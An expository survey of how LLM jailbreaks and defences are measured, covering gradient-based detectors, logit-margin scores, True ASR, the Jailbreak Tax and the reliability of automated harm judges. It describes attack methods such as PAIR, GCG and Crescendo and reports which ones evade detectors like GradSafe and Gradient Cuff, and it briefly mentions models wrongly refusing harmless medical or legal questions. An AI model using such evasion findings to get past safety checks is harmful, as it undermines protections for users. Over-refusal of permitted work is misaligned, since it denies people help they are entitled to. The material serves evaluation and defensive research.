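Some defences use gradients to detect jailbreak prompts. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) defines a refusal loss, the chance that the model will not refuse a prompt, and estimates it by sampling ten replies and checking each one for refusal phrases. This check has no usable gradient, so the method estimates one by adding small random vectors to the prompt's embeddings and measuring how the refusal rate changes.

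The detector has two steps. It rejects a prompt if the model refuses it more than half the time, and it rejects any remaining prompt whose gradient magnitude exceeds a threshold, set using harmless prompts. Hu and colleagues tested it on 100 AdvBench requests, each rewritten with six jailbreak methods, and on 100 harmless prompts from real users. To see what the gradient added, they also ran the detector without the second step:

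| Model | Detector | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal rate only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | With gradient, 1% threshold | 79.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | With gradient, 5% threshold | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | Refusal rate only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | With gradient, 1% threshold | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | With gradient, 5% threshold | 74.3% | 3.4% |

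The second column gives the percentage of harmless validation prompts that the detector is allowed to refuse. The gradient clearly improves detection, especially on Vicuna, which often complies with jailbreak prompts, so the first step has fewer refusals to detect.

This fits the idea of distance to a tie. A jailbreak prompt that gets past the first step is on the compliance side, and a steep gradient suggests a small change would bring the refusal back. But the steepness may have a simpler explanation, because the refusal loss is a probability, and probabilities change fastest near 50%. A prompt the model refuses half the time will have a gradient about five times as large as one it refuses 5% of the time, even if their log-odds are equally sensitive. Sampling noise also inflates the measured gradient more near 50%, because ten replies give a much noisier estimate of a 50% refusal rate than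 of a rate near zero. The second step may therefore partly detect prompts the model sometimes refuses, whether or not their log-odds are unusually sensitive. Comparing jailbreak and harmless prompts with equal refusal rates would separate the two explanations.

Hu and colleagues also designed three attacks against their own defence. One was an adapted version of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt. On Vicuna, it cut the share of jailbreak prompts refused from 69.4% to 35.6%. The other five combinations of attack and model changed the refusal rate by about 5 percentage points or less.

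The detector needs up to 110 sampled replies per prompt, although running them in parallel reduces the delay. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) describes a later method that calculates the gradient magnitude of an affirmative-reply loss at each token of the prompt. Chen, who also worked on Gradient Cuff, classes this method as sensitivity analysis, the study of how much an output changes when its input does.

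### Keeping only the direction

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) discards the gradient's magnitude and uses only its direction. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. This gradient is with respect to the weights, whereas the normalised margin uses a gradient with respect to the prompt's representation. GradSafe then measures the gradient's cosine similarity to an average gradient from known unsafe prompts. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (10, 0) has a similarity of 1 to (1, 0) and 0 to (0, 1).

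GradSafe needs only two unsafe and two safe reference prompts. It splits Llama-2-7B's weight matrices into about 2.5 million rows and columns, and keeps those where the unsafe prompts' gradients are much more similar to each other than to the safe prompts' gradients. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, GradSafe reached an AUPRC of 0.936, compared with 0.889 for Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content. AUPRC summarises how precise a detector remains as it catches more of the unsafe prompts, and guessing would score about 0.44 on XSTest. On ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755 and Llama Guard 0.635. GradSafe's ToxicChat score fell to 0.633 when it used the gradient over all the weights instead of the selected ones.

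Two further tests on XSTest suggest that the signal comes from safety training. Replacing the chat model with the base version of Llama-2 lowered the AUPRC to 0.574. Changing the paired reply from "Sure" to "I'm sorry" made little difference (0.914), but changing it to "I" lowered the AUPRC to 0.687, perhaps because "I" is an ambiguous opening. Xie and colleagues did not test whether keeping the gradient's length would help. It might, because a prompt that the model is already likely to answer with "Sure" should produce a small gradient.

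In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe on whole conversations. Their team included a co-author of the original method. They used 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and scored only the user's messages, in overlapping windows of one or more turns. Each conversation received the score of its highest-scoring window. For comparison, they used 183 harmless conversations written by a language model and 2,000 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs.

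With three-turn windows on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of those flags may have been justified, because the WildChat sample contained some jailbreak templates, which the team left in. Length could also have contributed, since the synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long and a longer conversation has more windows that might score high by chance. But a version that scored each conversation once, as a single text, did almost as badly, flagging 15.3% of the synthetic conversations and 90.7% of the real ones.

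More context made detection worse on this model, with AUROC falling steadily from 0.81 for single turns to 0.74 for seven-turn windows. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless turns pull the combined gradient away from the unsafe direction. They tried subtracting the effect of the context, removing directions common in harmless conversations, and building the reference from multi-turn examples, but none beat the basic method.

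GradSafe failed to detect Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocuous questions and escalates gradually. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, its AUROC was 0.50 with single turns, no better than chance, and 0.31 with three-turn windows, where the attacks generally scored lower than ordinary conversations. The user's messages stay close to normal in such attacks, and the harmful content appears in the model's replies, which GradSafe doesn't take as input.

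The results also varied by model. On Qwen2.5-7B, with a reference direction built for that model, the AUROC against the human-written jailbreaks ranged from 0.55 to 0.59. Scoring the whole conversation at once worked best on Qwen, the opposite of the pattern on Llama, so dilution can't be the general explanation.

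## Why can a high score go with a harmless response, and a low score with a harmful one?

A logit margin is based on the first word of a reply, but whether the reply is harmful depends on the words that follow. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's house. In the table, a high score is a positive margin, and a response is harmful if it would help the person break in.

| | Harmless response | Harmful response |
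|---|---|---|
| High score | "Sure" opens a reply that then declines to explain | "Sure" opens specific, correct instructions |
| Low score | "Sorry" opens a refusal | "Sorry, this is illegal" comes first, and correct instructions follow |

The two mismatches, a high score with a harmless response and a low score with a harmful one, can arise in several ways:

| Mismatch | Cause | Invented example |
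|---|---|---|
| High score, harmless response | Late refusal | "Sure, I can talk about home security, but I won't explain how to break in." |
| | Change of topic | "Sure" opens a short history of the door key. |
| | Vagueness | "Sure" opens a remark that burglars need tools and a plan. |
| | False information | "Sure" opens detailed instructions that wouldn't open any lock. |
| | Innocent request | The new wording asks how to protect a house from burglars, and the model answers in full. |
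| | Missing refusal word | "Regrettably", which isn't in the refusal set, opens a refusal. |
| Low score, harmful response | Apology or warning first | "Sorry, but this is illegal" comes before correct instructions. |
| | Missing compliance word | Correct instructions open with "The", which isn't in the compliance set. |
| | Rare reply | Most replies refuse, but one in fifty gives the instructions. |

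A change of wording can raise the score and reduce the harm at the same time. Suppose a prompt has a log-sum-exp margin of +2 and every reply opens with a listed token, so 88% of replies open with compliance. If 80% of those keep complying, 80% of the compliant ones stay on topic, and half of the on-topic answers are specific and correct, then about 28% of all replies are harmful. A second wording raises the margin to +4, and 98% of replies now open with compliance, but only 40% of the compliant ones stay on topic. The harmful share falls to about 16%. (Both figures leave out harmful replies that open with a refusal.)

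People who rate full replies face the same mixtures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale and counts replies as harmful from level 3 upwards. Level 2, "indirect refusal", covers replies that seem to engage but redirect the user or leave out what matters. Many of these could open with "Sure". Replies that largely comply but add doubts or disclaimers are level 4, even though some could open with "Sorry". Kumar and Ahuja's example, which opened with "I cannot" and then answered under a separate heading, would probably also be level 4.

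A low score can also describe the typical reply accurately but not the worst one. At a margin of −4, about 1.8% of replies open with compliance, so someone who samples 100 replies has an 84% chance of seeing at least one compliant opening. This matters for attacks that rely on repetition, such as Best-of-N, which Schwinn and colleagues describe as making up to 10,000 attempts per request.

### Mismatches that come from the word lists

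Some mismatches can come from the choice of refusal and compliance words rather than from how the reply continues. Li and Liu recalculated the margin for 100 AdvBench requests after changing only the lists of these words. The table gives the mean margin, with the sign reversed so that positive numbers favour compliance, and the share of requests on which the score favoured refusal.

| Word lists | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma, 2B |
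|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | −4.4 (99%) | −12.7 (100%) | −14.3 (100%) |
| Original lists plus synonyms | −4.4 (99%) | −12.7 (100%) | −14.3 (100%) |
| Three words on each side | −1.8 (85%) | +0.3 (52%) | −0.9 (79%) |
| Standardised leading spaces | −0.9 (86%) | −5.2 (96%) | −2.1 (91%) |

With the short lists, Llama appeared evenly balanced between refusal and compliance, although the model and the requests were the same. Its most likely first token on AdvBench requests is nearly always a refusal token from the original list, so most of the new positive scores must belong to requests it would refuse. The short refusal list probably leaves out "I", which opens most of Llama's refusals.

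The ranking of the requests changed too. For Gemma, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to 0.62 with the short lists and 0.48 with standardised spaces. Li and Liu conclude that researchers should report the exact tokens they used.

Adding synonyms had no effect because the highest-scoring tokens were already on the lists. Synonyms for "Sure" also don't cover answers that open with ordinary words such as "The".

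### True ASR and the affirmative opening

Li and Liu measure jailbreak success with what they call True ASR. An attempt counts only if a language model, given the request and the reply, judges that the reply doesn't refuse and is on the same topic as the request.

The second question can change the result completely. The table shows what happened when Li and Liu sent Qwen3-32B 520 AdvBench requests with different additions.

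| Addition | Replies that didn't refuse | Share of those on topic | True ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 28.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Affirmative phrase | 30.8% | 70.6% | 21.7% |
| GCG ending | 52.3% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Li and Liu's least successful ending | 88.3% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Li and Liu's most successful ending | 76.5% | 88.2% | 67.5% |

Counting only refusals would rank Li and Liu's least successful ending first. It avoided a refusal on 459 requests, but only 12 of those replies were on topic. Both of their endings came from a search for endings that raise the margin, so the search didn't reliably keep replies on topic. But they ran the search on smaller models and reused the endings on Qwen3-32B, and the table doesn't show the margin each ending produced there.

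True ASR catches changes of topic and many late refusals, but it misses most of the other mismatches. Under the topic question's instructions, any information on the topic is enough, so a vague or false answer can pass. The refusal question's instructions list phrases such as "I can't" and "Instead" as signs of refusal, so a reply that apologises and then answers may fail. Li and Liu also limited replies to 256 tokens, which could cut off a later refusal.

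Supplying only an affirmative opening gave a True ASR of between 5.2% and 68.9% across 13 models, with one attempt per request.

The paper is unclear about where the phrase went, which affects how much we can conclude from this about a compliant start. Li and Liu usually call it a suffix, which suggests that it ended the user's message. Elsewhere they say such phrases steer the first token of the reply, and they call one of them a prefix. If the phrase opened the reply, the compliant start was guaranteed, but about 95% of replies from the most resistant model, Qwen2.5-72B, still refused or went off topic. If it ended the user's message, the model could still open with "Sorry", and many of the failures may be ordinary refusals.

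The results for gemma-7b-it suggest that Li and Liu put the affirmative opening in the user's message. About 84% of the model's replies were refusals, and 94% of the rest stayed on topic. When Zhu and colleagues wrote an affirmative opening into the reply, direct refusals disappeared, so a refusal rate of 84% would be surprising if Li and Liu had done the same. But different models may explain some of the difference. Zhu and colleagues' experiment is the better evidence about compliant openings because every reply was certain to begin with one, and the answers still often failed.

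Li and Liu's range therefore shows that affirmative wording varies widely in effect between models, even within one family, since the highest figure came from Qwen2.5-0.5B. It doesn't show how often a reply that actually begins by complying goes on to help.

Li and Liu ran a separate experiment that gives some idea of how far True ASR is from harmfulness. They ran Llama Guard 3, a newer version of the classifier for unsafe content, on the replies. With eight different endings tried on each request, the mean True ASR across the 13 models was 76.9%, and Llama Guard 3 rated at least one successful reply safe on 17.5% of requests. On Qwen2.5-72B the two figures were 37.9% and 30.4%, so about four in five of the requests with a successful reply had at least one that Llama Guard 3 rated safe.

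Li and Liu suggest that the harmful content in the Qwen2.5-72B replies is subtler and harder to detect. But those replies might instead be harmless. An on-topic answer with nothing dangerous in it would count toward True ASR and pass the classifier, and these figures don't distinguish it from a harmful answer that the classifier missed.

### Answers that are on topic but wrong

Mismatches caused by false information are the hardest to measure, because few people can tell whether instructions for something dangerous would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then applying a jailbreak and checking whether the jailbroken models answered correctly.

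The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 school-level word problems from GSM8K, and competition mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty. They made models refuse these questions in three ways. Some models received a standing instruction to refuse the subject, which made Llama 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of the GSM8K questions. Others received further training on example refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded word problems to mention dangerous things, such as counting bombs instead of apples, so that the model's existing safety training would cause the refusal.

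For each of eight jailbreak methods, the team measured two things separately: how often the model gave an answer at all, and how often the answers it gave were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ original accuracy

The tax excludes refusals and replies that don't give an answer in the requested format. The format requirement probably excludes most vague or off-topic replies too. The tax therefore mostly measures wrong answers from a model that has complied.

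The largest tax was 92%. On Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt-rewriting method PAIR had a tax of 91% on GSM8K. The model was originally 93.9% accurate, so only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were right. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related method called TAP obtained answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%. One jailbroken model wrote out detailed working for a problem about a worker's pay but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

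Getting past a refusal doesn't always reduce accuracy. Simply telling the model to disregard the standing instruction didn't reduce it, and filling the prompt with example conversations reduced it only a little. The loss was about as large on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model as on the smaller ones. It also had no clear relationship with how often a method obtained answers, and if even that rate doesn't predict the loss, a logit margin can't be expected to.

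GCG is the tested method closest to a search guided by a logit score, because it rewards an affirmative opening. On GSM8K, it obtained answers about as often as TAP, but Nikolić and colleagues report vastly different taxes for the two. TAP's was among the highest, so GCG's must have been much lower. Optimising the opening therefore needn't make the answer wrong. Methods that rewrite the request may do more damage because they can change the question. In TAP and one version of PAIR, the team told the rewriting model not to change the question, but the new context could still mislead the model answering it.

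The tax may be somewhat too low or too high for any one method, because the original accuracy covers all the questions while the jailbroken accuracy covers only those the model answered. If a method obtained answers mainly to easy questions, its measured tax would be too low.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to harmful requests. A wrong number makes a maths answer worthless, but dangerous instructions with one error might still help someone. Nikolić and colleagues point out that earlier tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, found little loss of ability, though with only one jailbreak method. The models Nikolić and colleagues tested date from 2024.

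### Replies that barely get past a refusal

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues claim more broadly in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) that attacks which barely get past a refusal often produce false positives, replies that an automated judge labels harmful but a person doesn't. They cite Schwinn and colleagues for this and also ran their own human study.

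Schwinn and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to test five kinds of attack, including plain requests with repeated sampling, on four open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. A version of the StrongREJECT judge rated each reply from 0 to 1, and people then labelled 6,642 of the replies rated above 0.5. The paper's totals for harmful and harmless replies contradict each other, so they don't give a usable false-positive rate. But Schwinn and colleagues also report that the number of replies fell with each step up the five-point human rating scale. Among these replies, which the judge had scored as harmful, the most common human rating was therefore level 1, an explicit refusal.

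The raters assessed whether the model had complied, not whether its information was accurate, so code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. Wrong answers therefore don't explain those false positives. Requiring the answers to be useful as well could only have increased the number of false positives.

Limbach and colleagues say they set their judge's cut-off at 0.8 because the earlier study had found fewer false positives at higher cut-offs. One of the team then labelled a sample of replies above 0.8 without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The team used the share that were actually harmful to correct the attack success rates. The judge had overstated the success rate by up to 213%. With an overstatement that large, a reported rate of 63% would be corrected to about 20%.

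The correction lowered the success rate most on a version of Llama 3 with a strong defence. This is what one would expect if harmful replies are rare there, even when the judge is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| | Harmful replies in 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged replies that are harmful |
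|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack | 3,000 | 2,700 | 140 | 95% |
| Weak attack | 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% |

Replies that only partly comply may also be harder to judge. This fits the finding that a higher cut-off reduces false positives. Both explanations may be true. A better judge would help with ambiguous replies, but a person would still need to check rare successes.

The cut-off in these studies is a threshold on a judge's rating of the full reply, not a logit margin of zero. The results therefore don't show that a prompt with a margin of +0.5 produces harmless answers more often than one with a margin of +5. That seems plausible, since a model that is close to refusing might hedge more, but testing it would require human labels for replies at many different margins.

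False positives don't always change a comparison. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), which studies jailbreaks that use images, a person labelled 250 replies, including extra replies scored just above and below the judge's cut-off, and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Using human labels throughout would have changed the estimated success rate by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points, depending on the condition, but would not have reversed any of the paper's main comparisons.

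This sample included replies that the judge had called harmless, so it could reveal successes that the judge had missed. Schwinn and colleagues and Limbach and colleagues labelled only replies that the judge had called harmful, so their corrections could only lower the success rate. Their results are good evidence that false positives are common in those settings, but they don't show how many harmful replies the judge missed.

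### When refusal is the thing to measure

These mismatches are not a flaw in the score if the research question is about refusal. A developer may want to know whether a new round of training has weakened a model's tendency to refuse. If the model now answers a dangerous request, the training has failed even if the answer is poor, and a harmfulness rating near zero would not reveal the failure. A small model may know too little to give useful instructions however it is trained, so the harm in its answers would be a poor measure of how firmly it refuses.

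The Jailbreak Tax experiments show how little a score can have to do with harm. The models refused most of the questions even though all of them were harmless, and researchers could have used a margin to measure how firmly the models refused. A margin could also be measured for a model that refuses ordinary medical or legal questions because they resemble dangerous ones, although that model is wrong to refuse and its answers would not be harmful.

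Li and Liu used the margin to help test a repair. They trained two Qwen2.5 models to refuse requests with four of their endings, then tested the models on four endings left out of the training. The repair largely failed to carry over to these endings on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, where True ASR fell only from 83% to 63.8% and a new search guided by the margin reached 56.2%. It did carry over on the 7-billion-parameter model, where True ASR fell from 30.5% to 1.5% and the new search found nothing that worked.

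The margin guided the search in that experiment, but the judge's reading of the replies established the result. A similar division of work makes sense elsewhere, because each further claim about a jailbreak needs evidence that the margin can't provide:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The new wording favours the listed compliant openings more than the original did | The shift in the margin |
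| The model refuses less often | Full replies, checked for refusals at any point |
| The model answers the original request | Full replies, checked for refusals and for whether they answer the request |
| The answer would help someone do harm | Full replies, checked for harmful content and accuracy |

When there are too many replies to read, researchers can use the margin in place of the refusal check if they have already checked it against full replies from the same model to similar prompts. They still need another way to do the last two checks, because a prompt can make the answer irrelevant or wrong without changing the margin.

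## What measures harmfulness better, and what errors do those measures make?

A judge that reads the full reply measures harmfulness better than any score computed before the reply begins. But judges also make errors, and two judges can report very different success rates for the same replies. Researchers have also tried to improve logit-based measures, either by reading logits throughout the reply or by asking a model to grade the request.

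### Reading the margin throughout the reply

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* introduces Temporal Logit Observability (TLO), which calculates a margin before the reply starts and again at every token the model writes. TLO is meant to show when a model moves toward refusal or compliance, which a success rate does not measure.

TLO uses two fixed lists: 26 refusal entries, including "I cannot", "Sorry" and "illegal", and 21 compliance entries, including "Sure", "Step 1" and "Tutorial". It splits the entries into tokens and pools the tokens within each list, so the "1" in "Step 1" counts as a compliance token wherever it appears. At each step, TLO averages the ten highest logits from each list and subtracts the refusal average from the compliance average.

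This margin is not the log of any odds. A margin of zero doesn't mean that refusal and compliance are equally likely, because most of the ten tokens on each side may have almost no chance of coming next. The average margin before the reply was positive for all 12 combinations of model and attack in the paper, including two in which only 5% of attacks succeeded.

TLO then summarises each reply with the margin before the first token, the mean margin over the reply, and the crossing time, which is the first token at which the refusal average is higher. Raw margins mean different things on different models, so it calibrates the first two summaries against reference prompts:

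relative position = (successful attacks − all harmful prompts) ÷ (harmless prompts − all harmful prompts)

Each term is a mean for one model and one attack, and the harmless prompts use the same attack wording as the harmful ones. For example, on Llama with DeepInception, the margin before the reply averaged 4.43 for harmful prompts and 6.50 for harmless ones. Successful attacks had a relative position of 0.35, so their margin averaged about 5.15, which is 35% of the way from the harmful mean to the harmless mean.

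The harmful group includes the successful attacks, so the relative position moves toward zero as the success rate rises. At a success rate of 80%, the numerator is only a fifth of the difference in margin between successful and failed attacks. A value near zero therefore doesn't show that successes and failures had similar margins.

The experiment applied each of three attacks (GCG, DeepInception and a multi-turn attack) to 60 harmful prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Llama Guard 3 judged the 720 replies. DeepInception succeeded about equally often on Llama (55.0%) and Qwen (58.3%), but the relative position rose from 0.35 before the reply to 0.84 during it on Llama, and only from 0.14 to 0.31 on Qwen. The paper takes this as evidence that similar success rates can result from different processes. The evidence from this pair is fairly weak because Qwen's position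 was not reliably different from zero.

The paper's figures for predicting success say more about how much the extra readings help. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing.

| Predictor | AUROC, all 720 replies together | AUROC, average of the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the reply | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Mean margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
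| Mean margin over the whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Refusal keywords in the reply | 0.748 | 0.702 |

When all the replies were pooled, the margin before the reply was the weakest predictor, and waiting for five tokens helped considerably. But a predictor can do well on pooled replies partly by distinguishing easily jailbroken models from resistant ones. Within a single combination of model and attack, crossing time did slightly worse on average than keywords, and waiting for five tokens added little. The mean margin over the whole reply did best, but it requires the complete reply, which a judge could read instead. On Qwen with GCG, every logit summary was close to guessing.

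A positive mean margin is also weak evidence that an attack succeeded. It occurred in 92.3% of successful attacks but in 49.7% of failed ones too, so only about 55% of the replies with a positive mean margin were successful jailbreaks.

The paper also tests a rule that stops a reply if the refusal average has not become the higher of the two averages within five tokens. The rule cut the ASR from 39.6% to 13.1%. It stopped none of the plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0% of the harmless requests in attack wording. If the team applied the rule as written, the refusal average must have become the higher one early in every answer to a plain harmless request, so a negative margin on this scale can't simply mean refusal.

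In the paper's small Llama test, the margin separated successes from failures well with all five word lists. But its average before the reply ranged from −2.61 with the shortest lists to +4.00 with extra compliance words, so a cut-off of zero would give very different results depending on the lists. A larger test, on 11 of the 12 combinations, supports subtracting one list's score from the other's. The mean margin over the reply had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal list alone and 0.518 for the compliance list alone.

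TLO needs the full logits or the log-probabilities of its listed tokens. When the team kept only the top 20 tokens at each step, as a commercial interface might, at most about 3% of the listed tokens remained, and the resulting margins barely correlated with the full ones.

### Asking a model for a grade

Any list of refusal and compliance words will be incomplete. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking a model to grade how malicious a user's query is from 0 to 100, then reading the logits of the 101 number tokens at the position where the grade would appear.

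SelfGrader keeps only the 20 highest of these logits, converts them into probabilities and averages the corresponding numbers, weighted by probability. If the model gave 80 a probability of 60%, 90 a probability of 30% and 40 a probability of 10%, the grade would be 79. A second prompt asks how harmless the query is. SelfGrader subtracts that grade from 100 and averages the result with the first grade. If the second grade were 30, the final score would be the average of 79 and 70, which is 74.5. By default, SelfGrader blocks queries that score above 50.

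On Llama-3-8B, SelfGrader let through 2.5% of jailbreak queries from six attacks and blocked 1.9% of harmless ones. It blocked 29.3% of harmless queries without the harmlessness grade, and it let through 70.3% of the jailbreak queries without the graded examples in its prompt. Much of its accuracy therefore comes from the grading prompts.

SelfGrader can help a developer decide which queries to block, but its grade doesn't measure whether a jailbreak worked. It rates only the query, so the grade is the same whether the target model refuses or gives dangerous instructions. Only about 10% of the jailbreak queries in this test succeeded without any defence, so most of the queries that SelfGrader was right to block would have failed anyway.

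### What judges of the full reply rate

Refusal-keyword matching is the simplest way to check a reply. It takes little compute and is exactly reproducible, but it only detects refusal phrases. Its AUROC in the TLO experiment ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 across the 12 combinations. Keyword matching is still a useful baseline that a more elaborate refusal score should beat.

HarmBench's classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to judge whether a reply is an example of a given harmful behaviour. It takes a description of the behaviour and the reply, then compares the logits of "Yes" and "No". Its verdict therefore comes from a logit margin, as a jailbreak score does. The crucial difference is that the classifier's input includes the reply.

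StrongREJECT uses a language model to grade replies with a rubric. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply gets a score from 0 to 1 based on how convincing and specific it is. An empty answer should therefore score low, but a detailed and confident answer can score high even if it is wrong. A second version uses a smaller model trained to produce the score directly.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared these judges' scores with human ratings. HarmBench's classifier and both versions of StrongREJECT had almost no bias, meaning that their average scores were close to the human average. Scores that are too high and too low can cancel out in that average, so the paper also measured the average size of the error. Both versions of StrongREJECT had smaller average errors than all the other automated judges in the comparison.

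*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, a more recent comparison, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies and used the same 27-billion-parameter model for every judge that needed a general language model. On the first set, of 400 replies, JADES agreed with the human labels most often (92.3%), followed by StrongREJECT (89.5%) and HarmBench's classifier (88.3%). JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one.

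JADES beat StrongREJECT by only 11 replies on the first data set, which JADES's developers created. But it also came first on the second set, which other researchers created, with 95.2% against StrongREJECT's 93.0%. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier therefore remain reasonable choices, though StrongREJECT no longer has the best published agreement with people.

The second set contains 330 replies without explicit refusals, of which people labelled only 73 as successful. A judge that rejected every reply would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but about 35% of the replies it counted as successful were failures according to people.

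### One set of replies, five success rates

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested HarmBench's classifier and three small general models on 596 replies. Three people labelled each reply, and Gao used the majority label. Recall is the share of harmful replies that a judge catches, and precision is the share of its flagged replies that are harmful. The last column follows from Gao's figures.

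| Judge | Recall | Precision | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

The classifier overstated the success rate, and the general models understated it, two of them drastically. Gao did not tune the grading prompt, so another prompt might have improved the general models' recall. The replies also came from HarmBench's validation set for the classifier, which may have favoured the classifier.

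Gao recommends multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision to correct for false positives. This can go badly wrong when the attack is much weaker than those in the labelled sample, because precision falls as harmful replies become rarer. The judge's recall and false-positive rate give a better correction:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

HarmBench's classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless replies in Gao's sample as harmful. Suppose it flags 20% of the replies to a new attack. Multiplying that by the classifier's precision gives a success rate of about 17%, but correcting for its recall and false-positive rate gives about 5%. Even the 5% figure is reliable only if the recall and false-positive rate are the same on the new replies as on Gao's sample.

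### What kappa adds to raw agreement

Two judges can agree often by chance, especially if both give the same verdict on most replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *SARSteer* (2025), which studies refusals by models that process audio, gives the full counts for 500 replies:

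| | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People say safe | 271 | 43 |
| People say unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge and the people agreed on 454 replies, or 90.8%. The people called 62.8% of the replies safe and the judge called 54.8% safe. Random verdicts at those rates would agree about 51.2% of the time, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.512) ÷ (1 − 0.512), or about 0.81.

Agreement is high, but nearly all the disagreements are safe replies that the judge flagged as unsafe. It wrongly flagged 13.7% of the safe replies and missed only 1.6% of the unsafe ones. Kappa alone doesn't show this imbalance, which matters to anyone using the judge to estimate an attack success rate (ASR).

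Li and Liu used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge True ASR, their measure of whether a reply complies and stays on topic. They also assigned 300 labels themselves, without knowing which method had produced each reply. The Qwen judge agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.86). On a separate sample of 300 replies, it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash at a kappa of 0.633. If every rater had called half the replies successful, these values would mean agreement on about 90% and 82% of replies.

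The Qwen judge's agreement with Gemini, measured by kappa, was 0.622 for replies from Qwen models, 0.561 for Llama and 0.498 for Gemma. These figures give no sign that the Qwen judge was unusually lenient or harsh toward its own family, though two judges can share a bias. Using Gemini's verdicts left the ranking of the attack methods unchanged but reduced the lead of Li and Liu's endings over GCG's from 12.2 to 7.7 percentage points. Their conclusion about which method works better therefore seems more reliable than their estimate of the size of the difference.

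Kappa is hard to interpret when successful jailbreaks are rare. Suppose two judges each flag 10 of 1,000 replies, and both flag the same 5. They agree on 99% of all replies, but kappa is only about 0.49. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports this pattern when comparing StrongREJECT with a yes/no safety judge. In such cases, the counts of each kind of disagreement are more informative.

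Other studies also found large differences between judges. On *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while GPT-4.1-mini had a much lower false-positive rate but agreed with people less often overall. Two newer judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the target models. In the TLO experiment, the ASR on the same 720 replies was 33.3% according to a HarmBench classifier, 39.6% according to Llama Guard and 42.9% according to GPT-4o. The AUROC of crossing time also ranged from 0.734 to 0.804 depending on the judge, so the choice of judge affects how good a logit score appears.

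People find some of these replies hard to classify too. Two of the TLO researchers labelled 240 replies as safe, ambiguous or harmful, and agreed on 80.4% of them. After settling their disagreements, they classed 108 as ambiguous. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times, Llama Guard 102 times and the HarmBench classifier 88 times. These figures probably understate the automated judges' usual accuracy, because the team chose many replies on which those judges had disagreed.

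### Judges that react to style

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict depends on how a reply sounds. They added fixed text before or after 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals. Most of the eight judges barely changed their verdicts, but a few had specific weaknesses. Text that changed only the tone reversed up to 2.1% of the vulnerable judges' verdicts.

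Some of the additions had a much larger effect on GPT-4o-mini. Telling that judge to ignore tone reduced the effect about tenfold, so part of a judge's error can come from its instructions. The judges also differed on which target model was safest, and resampling the replies could change the ranking even without the added text.

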